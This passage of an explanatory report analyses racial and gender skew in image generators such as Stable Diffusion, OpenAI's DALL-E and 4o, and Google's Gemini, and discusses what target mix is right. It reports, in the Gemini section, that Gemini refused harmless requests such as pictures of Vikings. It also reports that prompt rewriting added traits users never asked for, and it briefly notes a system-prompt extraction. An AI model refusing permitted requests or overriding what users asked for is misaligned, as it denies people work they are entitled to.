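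Roos and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only the number of drawing steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, generally rising with more steps. They think that numerical errors in runs with few steps may lead to rarer results in some pictures. They didn't estimate the share of men among comparable LAION pictures, so this test doesn't show that Stable Diffusion amplified the gender imbalance in its training data.

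The two findings are compatible. Captions explain much of the apparent amplification that Seshadri and colleagues first measured, and the sampling settings can increase or reduce it. Anyone claiming that a model amplifies its data therefore has to specify the captions and the sampling settings.

LAION-400M was about 56% White and the 2023 portraits were at least 70% White, but this difference alone doesn't show that Stable Diffusion amplifies the racial skew in its data. The right comparison is with training pictures whose captions resemble "a photo of a person" and don't mention race. If caption writers usually don't mention that a person is White, that subset could already be 70% White.

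### Training for attractive pictures

LAION used a program called the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor to select pictures that people were likely to find attractive. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on the selected pictures, and version 1.5 received more of this training than 1.4. According to Taylor and colleagues, the predictor learned mostly from scores given by English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

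It isn't clear that this filter favoured White people. Taylor and colleagues found that pictures with captions mentioning Asian or African people were more likely to pass the strictest threshold than pictures with captions mentioning Caucasian or European people. The predictor may have given higher scores to pictures of Asian and African people. Or most captions for pictures of White people may not mention race, so a search for racial terms would miss those pictures. Counting words can't show which explanation is right, and "white" is also a common word for clothes and walls.

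Their test on art suggests that the predictor scores Western art higher, but the test is only loosely related to portraits. Among pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 35 of 2,289 European paintings passed the predictor's threshold, while none of the 6,191 works from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania did. Part of the gap may arise because the predictor scores flat, realistic pictures higher than photographs of objects.

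The evidence of a racial preference is stronger for reward models, programs that score a picture by how much people are likely to prefer it or how well it fits a prompt. Developers use them to filter pictures, compare generators and tune models. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how these scores affect the people in a picture. They started with pictures of people from particular groups and used prompts that didn't mention race. Software then repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the score.

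With two reward models, ImageReward and HPS, more than 80% of the pictures of Black people ended up showing people whom a classifier labelled White. These models also generally ranked White people highest in sets of matched pictures that differed mainly in race or gender. Some of the change might be a drift back to the generator's default, since the prompts didn't specify race. But the size of the effect depended on the reward model, and the rankings of matched pictures don't involve drift.

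This experiment changed the noise from which individual pictures were generated, whereas preference tuning changes the model. The experiment shows which way these scores can push a model, but not how far tuning has moved any released version of Stable Diffusion.

Reward models also respond to features of faces that are unrelated to how well a picture fits its prompt. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that several reward models trained on human preferences gave higher scores to attractive faces, even when each picture had a caption written for it. The study did not test race.

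Tuning can also widen the mix of people. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a version of Stable Diffusion 2 that researchers tuned by rewarding varied skin tones. It generated people with a wider range of skin tones than the original did. The effect of tuning on diversity therefore depends on what developers reward.

### Faster models and lost variety

Developers often make fast models like Turbo by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a slower one. This often reduces the variety of the images. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows distilled models producing pictures of toys, flowers and city streets with much the same structure from different random seeds. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) traces most of this loss to the student's first step. Training a small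 addition for that step alone restored much of the variety.

Neither study counts people by race. A loss of variety in the first step could make rare groups rarer if that step also largely determines what sort of person will appear, but this is conjecture. The best evidence about perceived appearance is still the shift in skin tones that *DefaultShift* measured in one Turbo model.

*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a test of shortening the drawing process, without distillation, in a small model trained on celebrity photographs. When the researchers cut the process to five steps, the 50,000 generated faces were less racially diverse and more often White.

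Speed doesn't always have this effect. Roos and colleagues found that using fewer steps made Stable Diffusion's pictures of lawyers slightly less male, and the Turbo model in the Virginia audit drew too few White people. When pictures become less varied, the group that gains depends on the model and the method.

### Four versions compared

*Newer Is Not Fairer*, a September 2026 comparison of Stable Diffusion versions, found that newer versions did not draw a wider racial mix of people. This suggests that later training and better data have not steadily reduced the skew. The comparison used 20 occupations, five phrasings of each prompt and the same 20 random seeds for every version, which gave 2,000 pictures per version.

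| Version | White | Asian | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 56.7% | 18.0% | 77.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 57.1% | 16.1% | 77.3% |
| SDXL | 60.7% | 13.3% | 81.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 62.0% | 15.2% | 70.1% |

Version 3 Medium produced the smallest share of men and the largest share of White people, so racial balance did not improve along with gender balance.

The White share rose by 5.3 percentage points between the oldest and newest versions, but the researchers didn't test the racial difference statistically. If each picture were an independent draw, the 95% margin of error would be about three points either way, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The actual margin is wider because the pictures share prompts and seeds.

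The labels add more uncertainty because DeepFace assigned them, and the researchers checked a sample for gender but not for race. They also set DeepFace to continue even if it failed to find a face. A change in visual style between versions of Stable Diffusion could shift DeepFace's error rate by a few percentage points. All four models generated images at 512 × 512 pixels, but Stability AI designed SDXL and version 3 for 1024 × 1024, which may have affected the faces those newer models produced.

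Even if the rise is real, the comparison can't show which change caused it, because several things changed between versions at once, including the network design and the training. The result is still good evidence that newer versions don't automatically produce a wider mix of races.

### Closed commercial models

Even Stability AI has become less open. As Taylor and colleagues note, it describes the training data of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large only as "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". For Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, outsiders can't inspect the training pictures and captions, measure the effect of preference tuning, or change the internal sampling settings.

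Balestri found a White share of roughly 96% in both products, far above the White share of the labelled people in LAION-400M. In the toy case, a prompt that fitted the larger group 1.45 times as well as the smaller one would turn a 60% share into 96% at a guidance strength of 7.5. So a modest association could in principle be enough to produce this skew, but this doesn't show that guidance caused it. OpenAI built an autoregressive generator into GPT-4o, so the diffusion formula may not describe its newer products. Prompt rewriting could also contribute to the skew.

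Besides switching prompt rewriting off, Google and OpenAI could run the same neutral prompts on versions of their models saved before and after preference tuning, to see whether the share of portraits showing White people rises after tuning.

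## OpenAI's image generators: prompt rewriting and the company's own figures

Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI published some figures on the people its image generators draw and a partial account of how it tried to correct the skew. Its main method was to use software to change the user's prompt before the image model received it.

### DALL-E 2: a word added to the prompt

In July 2022, OpenAI announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that it had changed how DALL-E 2 handles prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". The change was meant to make the pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population. In the company's internal test, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI gave only the ratio, so the share who said this before the change could have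 been anything up to about 8%. A rise from 1% to 12% would fit, as would a rise from 8% to nearly 100%.

The announcement didn't explain the method, so users worked it out by requesting pictures of signs. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes how Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". Software had apparently added the word to the end of his prompt, and the image model drew it as the sign's text. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

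This method leaves the image model's default alone and overrides it some of the time. Let *p* be the default mix, *q* the mix of racial terms that the software adds, and *a* the share of prompts that receive a term. If the model always draws what the term specifies, the resulting mix is

$$m = (1-a)\,p + a\,q$$

and its total variation distance from *q* is

$$\mathrm{TVD}(m,q) = (1-a)\,\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)$$

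Adding a term to three quarters of the prompts would therefore cut the distance to a quarter of what it was, because the other prompts would still get the old default. The reduction would be smaller if the model sometimes ignored the added term. OpenAI did not give a value for *a* in its announcement.

Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster" in the same article, because it does not alter the culture that produced the training data. She is right that the model keeps its default. But a user who asks for a firefighter sees only the finished pictures, so for that user correcting the prompt can work as well as correcting the model.

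### DALL-E 3: ChatGPT writes the prompt

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI replaced the added word with a full rewrite of the prompt. When a user asks ChatGPT for a picture, the language model GPT-4 writes a longer prompt for the image model. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this step adds details to make vague requests more interesting, removes the names of public figures and gives people specific attributes.

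Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try an early version. The people in the pictures it generated were mostly White, young and female. In response, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's prompt rewriting to describe a wider range of people when the user's prompt did not specify these traits.

Some of the standing instructions for rewriting prompts became public. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reported that they were unusually complex for a chat product. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, users quoted a rule requiring the model to state the descent and gender of each person in every image. One of them had discovered the rewriting by accident and wanted OpenAI to publicise it.

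OpenAI compared several versions of prompt rewriting. It could tune ChatGPT's instructions, have another language model rewrite ChatGPT's version again, or do both.

| Instructions to ChatGPT | No further rewrite | Further rewrite by GPT-4 | Further rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on several sub-tasks, and OpenAI warns that they are meaningful only relative to one another. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. That version raised the score by 3.2 points, about a fifth of the best version's 16.3-point gain.

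These tests mainly evaluated text. For demographic bias, they checked whether the software rewrote the right prompts and which races and genders it added. The card gives no racial breakdown of the resulting images, so a good score would not prove that the image model drew what the rewritten prompt described.

OpenAI also says that rewriting can change the meaning of a prompt, introduce its own biases or go against what the user wants. In one example, a scene of tiny potato kings and their potato subjects gained a middle-aged Filipino man and a young White woman with freckles. In another, adding "Japanese" to the description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park also changed the blurred background.

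A racial term can also affect people it doesn't describe. OpenAI prompted DALL-E 3 for a woman playing the violin beside a man with a guitar, and specified only the man's race. When the prompt described him as "Asian", the violinist looked Asian too, but when it described him as "African", her appearance didn't match his. A rewriting step that specifies one person's race may change how the others in the group look by accident. This is a single pair of prompts, and OpenAI doesn't report in the card how often this happens.

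### The figures of March 2025

OpenAI published the racial shares of people in its generated images when it replaced DALL-E 3 with 4o image generation, the generator built into GPT-4o. It tested prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. These are the results for individuals, in FairFace's seven racial categories.

| Perceived race | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
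|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |

The total variation distance from equal shares for the seven groups fell from 0.76 to 0.57, mostly because the share of Black people rose. The share of East Asian people fell, and both generators produced few or no Southeast Asian people. The card doesn't include the number of prompts OpenAI used or the error rate of its labels, so a 0% could mean that a group was absent or that its share rounded down to zero.

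The DALL-E 3 column is surprising because OpenAI had tuned the product's prompt rewriting for diversity. According to a footnote, a chat model calls DALL-E 3 as a tool, so the test probably included the rewriting step. If so, even with rewriting, the software labeled the person White in at least nine pictures in ten and almost never Black. That is hard to reconcile with a rule to state each person's descent and vary it. OpenAI may have changed the rule by 2025, or ChatGPT may often have failed to apply it. The card doesn't compare results with and without rewriting, so it doesn't isolate the rewriting's effect.

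In 2023 most of the people in the trial users' pictures were female, but in 2025 OpenAI found that 86% of the individuals DALL-E 3 depicted were men. The trial users chose their own subjects, while the 2025 test included job titles, which often produce pictures of men.

Skin tone changed along with race. The share of individuals with light skin fell from 90% to 59%, and the share with dark skin rose from zero to 12%. The classifier labelled 19% of 4o's individuals Black, and none had very dark skin, so at least 7% of all individuals were labelled Black but rated as having medium or light skin.

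OpenAI's reference distribution also changed over these years. In 2022 it was the world's population. In the 2023 card, OpenAI acknowledged that its chosen mix might not match any specific culture or region. By 2025, the company declined to name a single correct balance and eventually wanted defaults to suit each user's location. It also planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, which would change the model's default instead of the prompt.

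### Two measures of variety

OpenAI regards the racial shares as background information and prefers two other measures. One is the frequency of heterogeneous outputs, the share of prompts that yield more than one racial group when the generator runs them 20 times. The other is Shannon entropy, scaled so that 0 means everyone belongs to one group and 1 means all seven groups are equally common. (The card calls this measure "skew", although a higher value means less of it.)

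| Measure, individuals | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with more than one group in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |
| Scaled entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The first measure is easy to satisfy, since a prompt passes even if 19 of the 20 people are White. A generator that drew White people 91% of the time for every prompt would pass about 85% of the time, the same score as 4o. The measure is good at finding prompts that always give the same result, but it is a weak measure of balance.

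The entropy figures seem too low for the racial shares that OpenAI reports. For DALL-E 3, the four groups with a share above zero give

$$H = -(0.90\log_2 0.90 + 0.07\log_2 0.07 + 0.02\log_2 0.02 + 0.01\log_2 0.01) \approx 0.585 \text{ bits}$$

The maximum entropy for seven groups is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, so the scaled value is 0.585 / 2.81, or 0.21. OpenAI reports 0.13. The same calculation for 4o gives 1.50 bits, which scales to 0.53, while OpenAI reports 0.36.

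OpenAI probably calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results, though the card doesn't explain the averaging. If so, the gap between the pooled figure and that average is the variation between prompts, which comes to 0.08 for DALL-E 3 and 0.17 for 4o, or about 0.22 and 0.49 bits.

Part of the gap could come from small samples. A set of 20 pictures often misses a rare group, which makes the measured entropy too low. If every prompt had exactly the pooled mix, the entropy of sets of 20 would average about 0.17 for DALL-E 3 and 0.47 for 4o. The reported values are lower than that, so sample size can't explain the whole gap.

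The other measure supports this reading without any assumption about averaging. If every DALL-E 3 prompt drew White people 90% of the time, all 20 people drawn for a prompt would be White about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). In the test, 48% of prompts yielded only one group. For 4o, the same calculation gives about 0.03%, and the actual figure was 15%.

With DALL-E 3, the chat model sometimes answered without making a picture, and a prompt with fewer pictures is less likely to show a second group. But this would explain the whole 48% only if a typical prompt had yielded about seven pictures out of 20.

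So 4o's 67% is an average over prompts with quite different results. For some prompts, the generator drew one group every time, while for others the mix must have been wider than the overall shares suggest. The card doesn't list results by prompt, so we can't tell which prompts produced only one group, or whether that group was always White.

### Why 67% and 96.9% can both be right

Ten months after OpenAI's card, Balestri's audit of the later GPT Image 1.5 found that 96.9% of the people in its images were labeled White. The two tests differed in almost every way, so their figures don't contradict each other.

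The model is an obvious difference. OpenAI's own test showed a gap of 23 percentage points between DALL-E 3 and 4o on the same prompts, so changing the model can shift the White share substantially. OpenAI may have narrowed or widened the default between 4o and GPT Image 1.5.

The prompts also differed. Balestri combined near-synonyms of "a person" with "photorealistic", while OpenAI's set included moods and jobs. If 4o responds to "happy" as the open models in Wei and colleagues' audit did, a prompt like "a happy person" would make its output look more diverse than "someone, photorealistic".

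Balestri also used the model through a developer interface, not through ChatGPT. OpenAI noted in 2023 that these two routes to DALL-E 3 sometimes had different safeguards and could produce different results. An instruction to diversify the people in images would not affect a developer's request if it existed only in ChatGPT.

Balestri used DeepFace with five categories, while OpenAI used FairFace's seven. DeepFace may have labelled some Latino and Middle Eastern people White, but a 30-point gap is too large for that alone to explain.

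On OpenAI's measure, Balestri's White share of 96.9% means that a set of 20 pictures would contain more than one group about 47% of the time. That is close to DALL-E 3's 52% and far below 4o's 85%. The different prompts alone might explain the gap with 4o, so these figures don't show that OpenAI's generators got worse after it. Running Balestri's four prompts on 4o, or OpenAI's prompts on GPT Image 1.5, would show whether they did.

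### The system cards of 2026

Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated 21 April, nor its September card for Images 2.5 contains a demographic table. The April card reports how well the safety filters catch pictures that break the company's rules, based on 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to produce violations. The September card breaks similar results down by type of violation, including sexual content, violence and hate.

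Neither card gives a reason. Without new figures, readers can't tell from the cards whether the 67% White share of March 2025 has changed, or whether Southeast Asian people still don't appear. OpenAI has since released another version, and according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion pictures a week with the company's products.

### How rewriting can add skew

The equation for DALL-E 2 implies that prompt rewriting can reduce or increase a skew. A hypothetical generator might draw group A 80% of the time by default, with a rewriting step that names a group in 60% of prompts. The share of A falls to 62% if the step chooses A in half of those prompts, and rises to 89% if it chooses A in 95% of them. A language model that writes "a man with light brown hair and blue eyes" has much the same effect without naming a race.

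Park and colleagues compared eight open models and found more skew in those that use a language model. They also tested prompt expansion by giving Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba, short job prompts and asking for longer descriptions. It often added details that nobody had requested, such as "his", "woman" or "late 40s".

The researchers then scored how far the generated people were from an equal mix, where 0 is equal shares and 1 is a single group. Based on labels from one of the programs they used, the ethnicity score in Qwen-Image rose from 0.725 with the short prompts to 0.939 with the expanded ones, and in SANA 1.5 from 0.773 to 0.827.

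Part of this rise may have occurred because the researchers made ten pictures from each expanded description, so any detail in the text applied to all ten. A product that wrote a new description for every request could vary such details, but if the descriptions were nearly the same each time, users would still get the same sort of person.

In most of the models in this experiment, a language model reads the user's prompt together with the system prompt and passes on numbers rather than a rewritten prompt. Park and colleagues tested the system prompt's effect on ethnicity by removing it and by replacing it with one that the language model wrote for each user prompt. The language model first had to consider which stereotypes the user's prompt might trigger, and then wrote an instruction to vary whatever the user had left open.

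| Ethnicity score, all prompts | SANA 1.5 | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.828 | 0.826 |
| No system prompt | 0.799 | 0.809 |
| System prompt written for each request | 0.709 | 0.741 |

The default instruction added a little racial skew, since removing it lowered the score by 0.03 in one model and 0.02 in the other. The vast majority of the skew remained, so the instruction was at most a minor cause. The scores don't show which groups gained.

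On the short job prompts, a fairness instruction that was the same for every request raised the average bias score for gender, age, ethnicity and appearance from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA and from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image. The instruction written for each request lowered those scores to 0.746 and 0.804, although SANA's pictures then matched their prompts slightly less well.

The researchers also tried rewriting the user's prompt while leaving the system prompt in place, which is closer to what OpenAI did with DALL-E 3. This hardly helped, as the score fell to 0.850 in Qwen-Image and rose to 0.862 in SANA. In one case, "A doctor" became "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which varies the settings but leaves the doctor's appearance to the model's default. DALL-E 2's blunt method of adding "black" or "female" to prompts did specify the person's race or gender.

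### What commercial systems write into prompts

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied the rewritten prompts that DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 return to developers, which ordinary users of the websites don't see. The study is about objects, clothes and settings and doesn't count the people in the pictures by race, so it bears on racial skew only indirectly.

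The researchers wrote 280 English prompts for everyday situations, such as "a living room", with 20 for each of 14 subjects. They sent each prompt once without a place and once for each of 31 pairings of a language with a country or region, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. Each system therefore received 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

To find the systems' default, they compared the rewritten prompt for each place with the rewritten prompt that had no place. The score was 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two prompts' embeddings, so a low score means that naming the place changed the rewrite little. The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, so prompts that named no place were rewritten most like prompts for the United States. The United Kingdom came next. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest average, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E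 3.

A high score can be appropriate, since a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Ohio. So Urman and colleagues also looked for words that a system added for one place regardless of the subject. For the Swiss and Finnish prompts with the highest scores, 77% to 96% of the rewritten prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words. Finland got "snow" and "birch" even in prompts about advertising or politics. Egypt got "pyramid" and "sphinx", and Mexico got "sombrero" and "cactus".

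To test whether these words changed what an image model drew, the researchers used the prompts for four English-speaking countries and the version that named no place. They gave both the original prompts and the GPT Image 1.5 rewrites to SDXL Lightning and Flux 2, two open models that don't rewrite prompts, and kept all other settings the same. They then compared a vision-language model's descriptions of the pictures.

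The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures. The study scored how narrow and repetitive the distinctive vocabulary was, and the average score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in Flux. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of the United Kingdom, only after the prompts were rewritten. The same model generated both sets of pictures in each comparison, so the rewriting must have caused the difference.

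India was a partial exception. Both image models drew bindis (marks worn on the forehead) and dhotis (wrapped garments) from the original prompts, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Switching off the rewriting would remove only the stereotypes it added.

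## Google's Gemini in 2024 and the dispute over the right mix

OpenAI had been changing prompts since 2022 to widen the racial mix of people in its images. Google tried a similar correction in its Gemini chatbot in February 2024, but Gemini drew racially mixed groups for prompts about historical settings where such groups would not have existed. About three weeks later, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

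### What users asked for and what Gemini drew

Much of the argument began with a former Google employee, who wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge White people. He had asked for "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman", among others, and the pictures he posted seemed to show only, or almost only, people of colour, according to Robertson in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*. Right-wing accounts then asked Gemini for pictures of historical figures. The pictures that spread furthest showed a Black woman as an American founding father, and Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Nazi era. The Associated Press reported in The Star's *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes ‘overcompensate’ for diversity* (2024) that it could not verify which prompts had produced them.

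Tests by Robertson and a colleague at The Verge are better evidence, because they knew the prompts.

| Prompt | People who appeared in the pictures |
|---|---|
| a German soldier from 1943 | a White man, a Black man and an Asian woman |
| a US senator from the 1800s | three women of colour and an Asian American man |
| the Founding Fathers | almost only White men |
| an American woman | several women, two of whom looked White |

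The third row doesn't match the viral pictures. Google had said by then that it was working on the problem, so it may already have fixed that prompt, or the results may have varied.

The images of senators were wrong mainly because they showed women, and no woman sat in the Senate until 1922. Showing every senator of the period as White would also have been wrong, because two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, served in the 1870s.

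Gemini introduced these pictures as showing "diverse" senators, though the prompt hadn't used that word. This suggests that the chat model added a request for diversity before the image model drew anything, much as ChatGPT did for DALL-E 3.

### The two faults Google named

Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people on 22 February and explained why the next day. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president in charge of search, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. He said the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that Gemini had also become too cautious over time and refused harmless requests.

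Reporters also saw the second fault. Gemini refused to draw Vikings for one Verge reporter, and Robertson could not get an image of an American president from the 1800s. It also turned down the Associated Press's requests for images of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square. According to a headline in Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, some users complained that Gemini would not show White people or their achievements. Raghavan replied that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create pictures of any group. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff in a letter quoted by Fortune (2024) that some responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable".

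Google restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, first for paying subscribers writing in English. Google's *New in Gemini* cites technical improvements and better tests, and rules out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of children. The announcement gives no figures for the racial makeup of the generated pictures and doesn't mention what happened to the diversity tuning.

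In Balestri's January 2026 audit, almost all the people a later Google model drew were labelled White. If Google was still correcting for race, the correction had almost no effect on those requests.

### Why one correction cannot suit every prompt

The arithmetic used earlier for DALL-E 2 shows what went wrong. If software adds racial terms from a mix *q* to a share *a* of prompts, the output for an open prompt such as "a person" moves that fraction of the way towards *q*. Now take a prompt whose context fixes the right mix, *r*, and suppose that the model would have drawn *r* without help. The corrected mix is then

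$$m = (1-a)\,r + a\,q$$

and its total variation distance from the right answer is

$$\mathrm{TVD}(m,r) = a\,\mathrm{TVD}(q,r)$$

Suppose *a* is 0.75, *q* gives seven groups equal shares, and every German soldier in the picture should be White. The distance between *q* and *r* is 6/7, so the error is about 0.64. The setting that removes three quarters of the error on "a person" therefore gives the wrong race to about 64 of every 100 German soldiers. A lower *a* would reduce this error, but it would weaken the correction on open prompts by the same proportion.

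The solution is to let *a* depend on the prompt, so software has to judge whether the context determines who should appear. Raghavan distinguished roughly between requests for a person walking a dog, where the user may want a range of people, and requests for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or people in a particular historical setting, where the user should get what they asked for. "A Swedish woman" falls between the two. Most Swedish women would look White to most viewers but many would not, so neither leaving the prompt alone nor applying the usual *q* will produce the right mix.

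Small sets of pictures make it harder for outsiders to tell what rule a generator follows. If a generator matched the United States population, which is about 58% non-Hispanic White, a set of four American women would include no White woman about 3% of the time. If it gave seven racial groups equal shares, that would happen 54% of the time, so a screenshot with no White women is weak evidence of a rule against drawing them.

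Researchers have since begun to measure how much diversity instructions reduce accuracy. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduced a benchmark that compares the race and gender of the people a model draws in historical scenes with those of the actual participants. In its opening example, a model given a diversity instruction misrepresented who the Founding Fathers were. The proposed remedy is to look up the historical facts first and add them to the image prompt.

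*Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) tests for both too little variety in pictures of a "CEO" and too much in pictures of a "pope". It compares three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The first steers every picture towards variety during generation. The second does so only for traits that a language model has classified as open to variation. The third writes the chosen traits into the prompt. This third method scored best on every measure, adding variety for open prompts without making the pictures for fixed prompts less accurate.

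This seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that rewriting prompts hardly helped, but their rewriter produced phrases like "in diverse settings", while this one had to either name a trait or leave it unspecified. Even a correction method that can identify a prompt about a pope needs a target mix for a prompt like "a CEO", and a benchmark can't determine what that mix should be.

### One output, three verdicts

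OpenAI's 2025 test of 4o image generation found that 67% of the people in the images looked White. That share is slightly or far too high, depending on what it is compared with.

| Reference | White share | Surplus in 4o's output |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 census (White, not Hispanic) | 58% | 9 points |
| Seven equal shares | 14% | 53 points |
| World, as Wei and colleagues estimated it | 11% | 56 points |

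The 9-point surplus depends on how the categories are matched. The 2020 census counted people of Middle Eastern origin as White, while OpenAI listed them separately at 5%. Adding that 5% to OpenAI's White share raises the surplus to about 14 points.

The reference also changes which group is short. Black people made up 19% of 4o's individuals, more than an equal seventh and more than their share of the American population, which is about 12%. Latino people made up 5%, against about 19% in the census, so by that standard theirs was the largest shortfall. (Some of it may come from classifier errors.)

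An auditor also has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Smith and colleagues found that most studies name a target but no tolerance, so there is no standard for a model to pass or fail. They cite one result that does use a tolerance. In the 2023 study by Naik and Nushi, only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of American workforce figures. 4o's White share is more than five points from the census figure but within ten, unless Middle Eastern people are counted as White, in which case it misses the ten-point tolerance too.

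### The candidates

*Equal shares* require no census data, and every group on the list appears often enough for ordinary users to notice. OpenAI seems to have used this target for a time. Semafor reported that Dylan Patel, of the publication SemiAnalysis, got ChatGPT to reveal an instruction to "use all different descents with equal probability". The result depends on how finely the list divides people. FairFace has separate categories for East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people, so equal shares would make 43% of the people Asian in a broad sense. With Balestri's five categories, the figure would be 20%. The principle gives no reason to prefer either list, and it assigns no share to groups that are missing from both.

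The *national population* is familiar and well documented, and it is the obvious reference for "an American woman". But Google and OpenAI sell to many countries. Small groups would also rarely appear at census rates. A group that makes up 1% of the population would appear in about one of every 25 sets of four pictures.

OpenAI chose the world population as its target in 2022, and Raghavan's remark about users from all over the world suggests the same target. This target favours no country, but it gives a user in Nigeria, Japan or Poland mostly people who look unlike their neighbours, and it is only a rough estimate.

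Matching the *user's locality*, which OpenAI has said it eventually wants to do, would solve that problem, but a child in an almost entirely White town would then see almost entirely White pictures. The software would also need to know where the user is, and the picture may be meant for somewhere else, as when a user in Helsinki makes a poster for Lagos.

For prompts that name a job, the most literal standard of accuracy is the racial makeup of its workforce, and an editor illustrating an article on American lawyers might reasonably want that. But five per cent of American lawyers are Black, and *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* objects that a generator that reproduced this figure could reinforce the exclusion behind it. The Virginia team doesn't settle whether models should show the present or a more equal future, and suggests that one school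 district might choose local accuracy while another chose the more equal future. Workforce figures also don't provide a standard for prompts that name no job, such as "a person" or "someone smiling".

The case for *no intervention* is that nobody at the company picks a racial mix or changes the user's words, and a user who wants a particular group can ask for it. That approach would have prevented the multiracial soldiers. But the default isn't neutral, because caption habits, sampling settings and preference scores all shape it, and developers choose the last two. In Balestri's audit, the default was about 96% White, much further from the American or world population than 4o's 67%.

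None of these objections rules out a target for every use. The best target for a history lesson is a poor one for a recruitment poster, which is a reason to let the person who knows the image's purpose choose.

### Letting the user declare a target

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) proposes setting the mix openly. The user picks equal shares, national or world figures, or a custom mix. A language model looks up the relevant statistics, cites its sources and gives a confidence level. The program then writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the pictures among those prompts in the chosen proportions. It keeps a file of the target, the sources and the rewritten prompts, so anyone can check the output against what the user requested.

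In the paper's example for "doctor", the language model returns 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. For 20 pictures, that means 11 White doctors, four Asian, one Black and four others. For four pictures, rounding to the nearest whole number gives two White doctors, one Asian, one other and no Black doctors. A user who always asked for four would never see a Black doctor, despite the 5.8% target. Choosing the group at random for each picture, with these percentages as the probabilities, would avoid this.

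Nizam and Davis tried the method on 36 prompts and four image models, including DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Before the change, more than two thirds of the doctors and CEOs had light skin. Afterwards, skin tones shifted toward the declared target. The researchers could check this directly when the target was equal shares of skin tones, but they decline to read race from faces, so the experiment doesn't show whether a target stated in racial terms was met.

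An earlier tool, presented in *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025), gives users a slider for each group and a button that sets all the sliders equal. After each round, it counts the new pictures to show whether the mix has changed.

Both tools suit someone carefully making a large set of pictures. Most people who type "a doctor" will not set a target, so the product must use its own. In their experiments, Nizam and Davis's program searches for worldwide statistics by default and uses equal shares of six skin types if it finds no reliable ones. The proposal makes the default visible and easy to change, but it doesn't end the dispute over what the default should be.

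### The political argument

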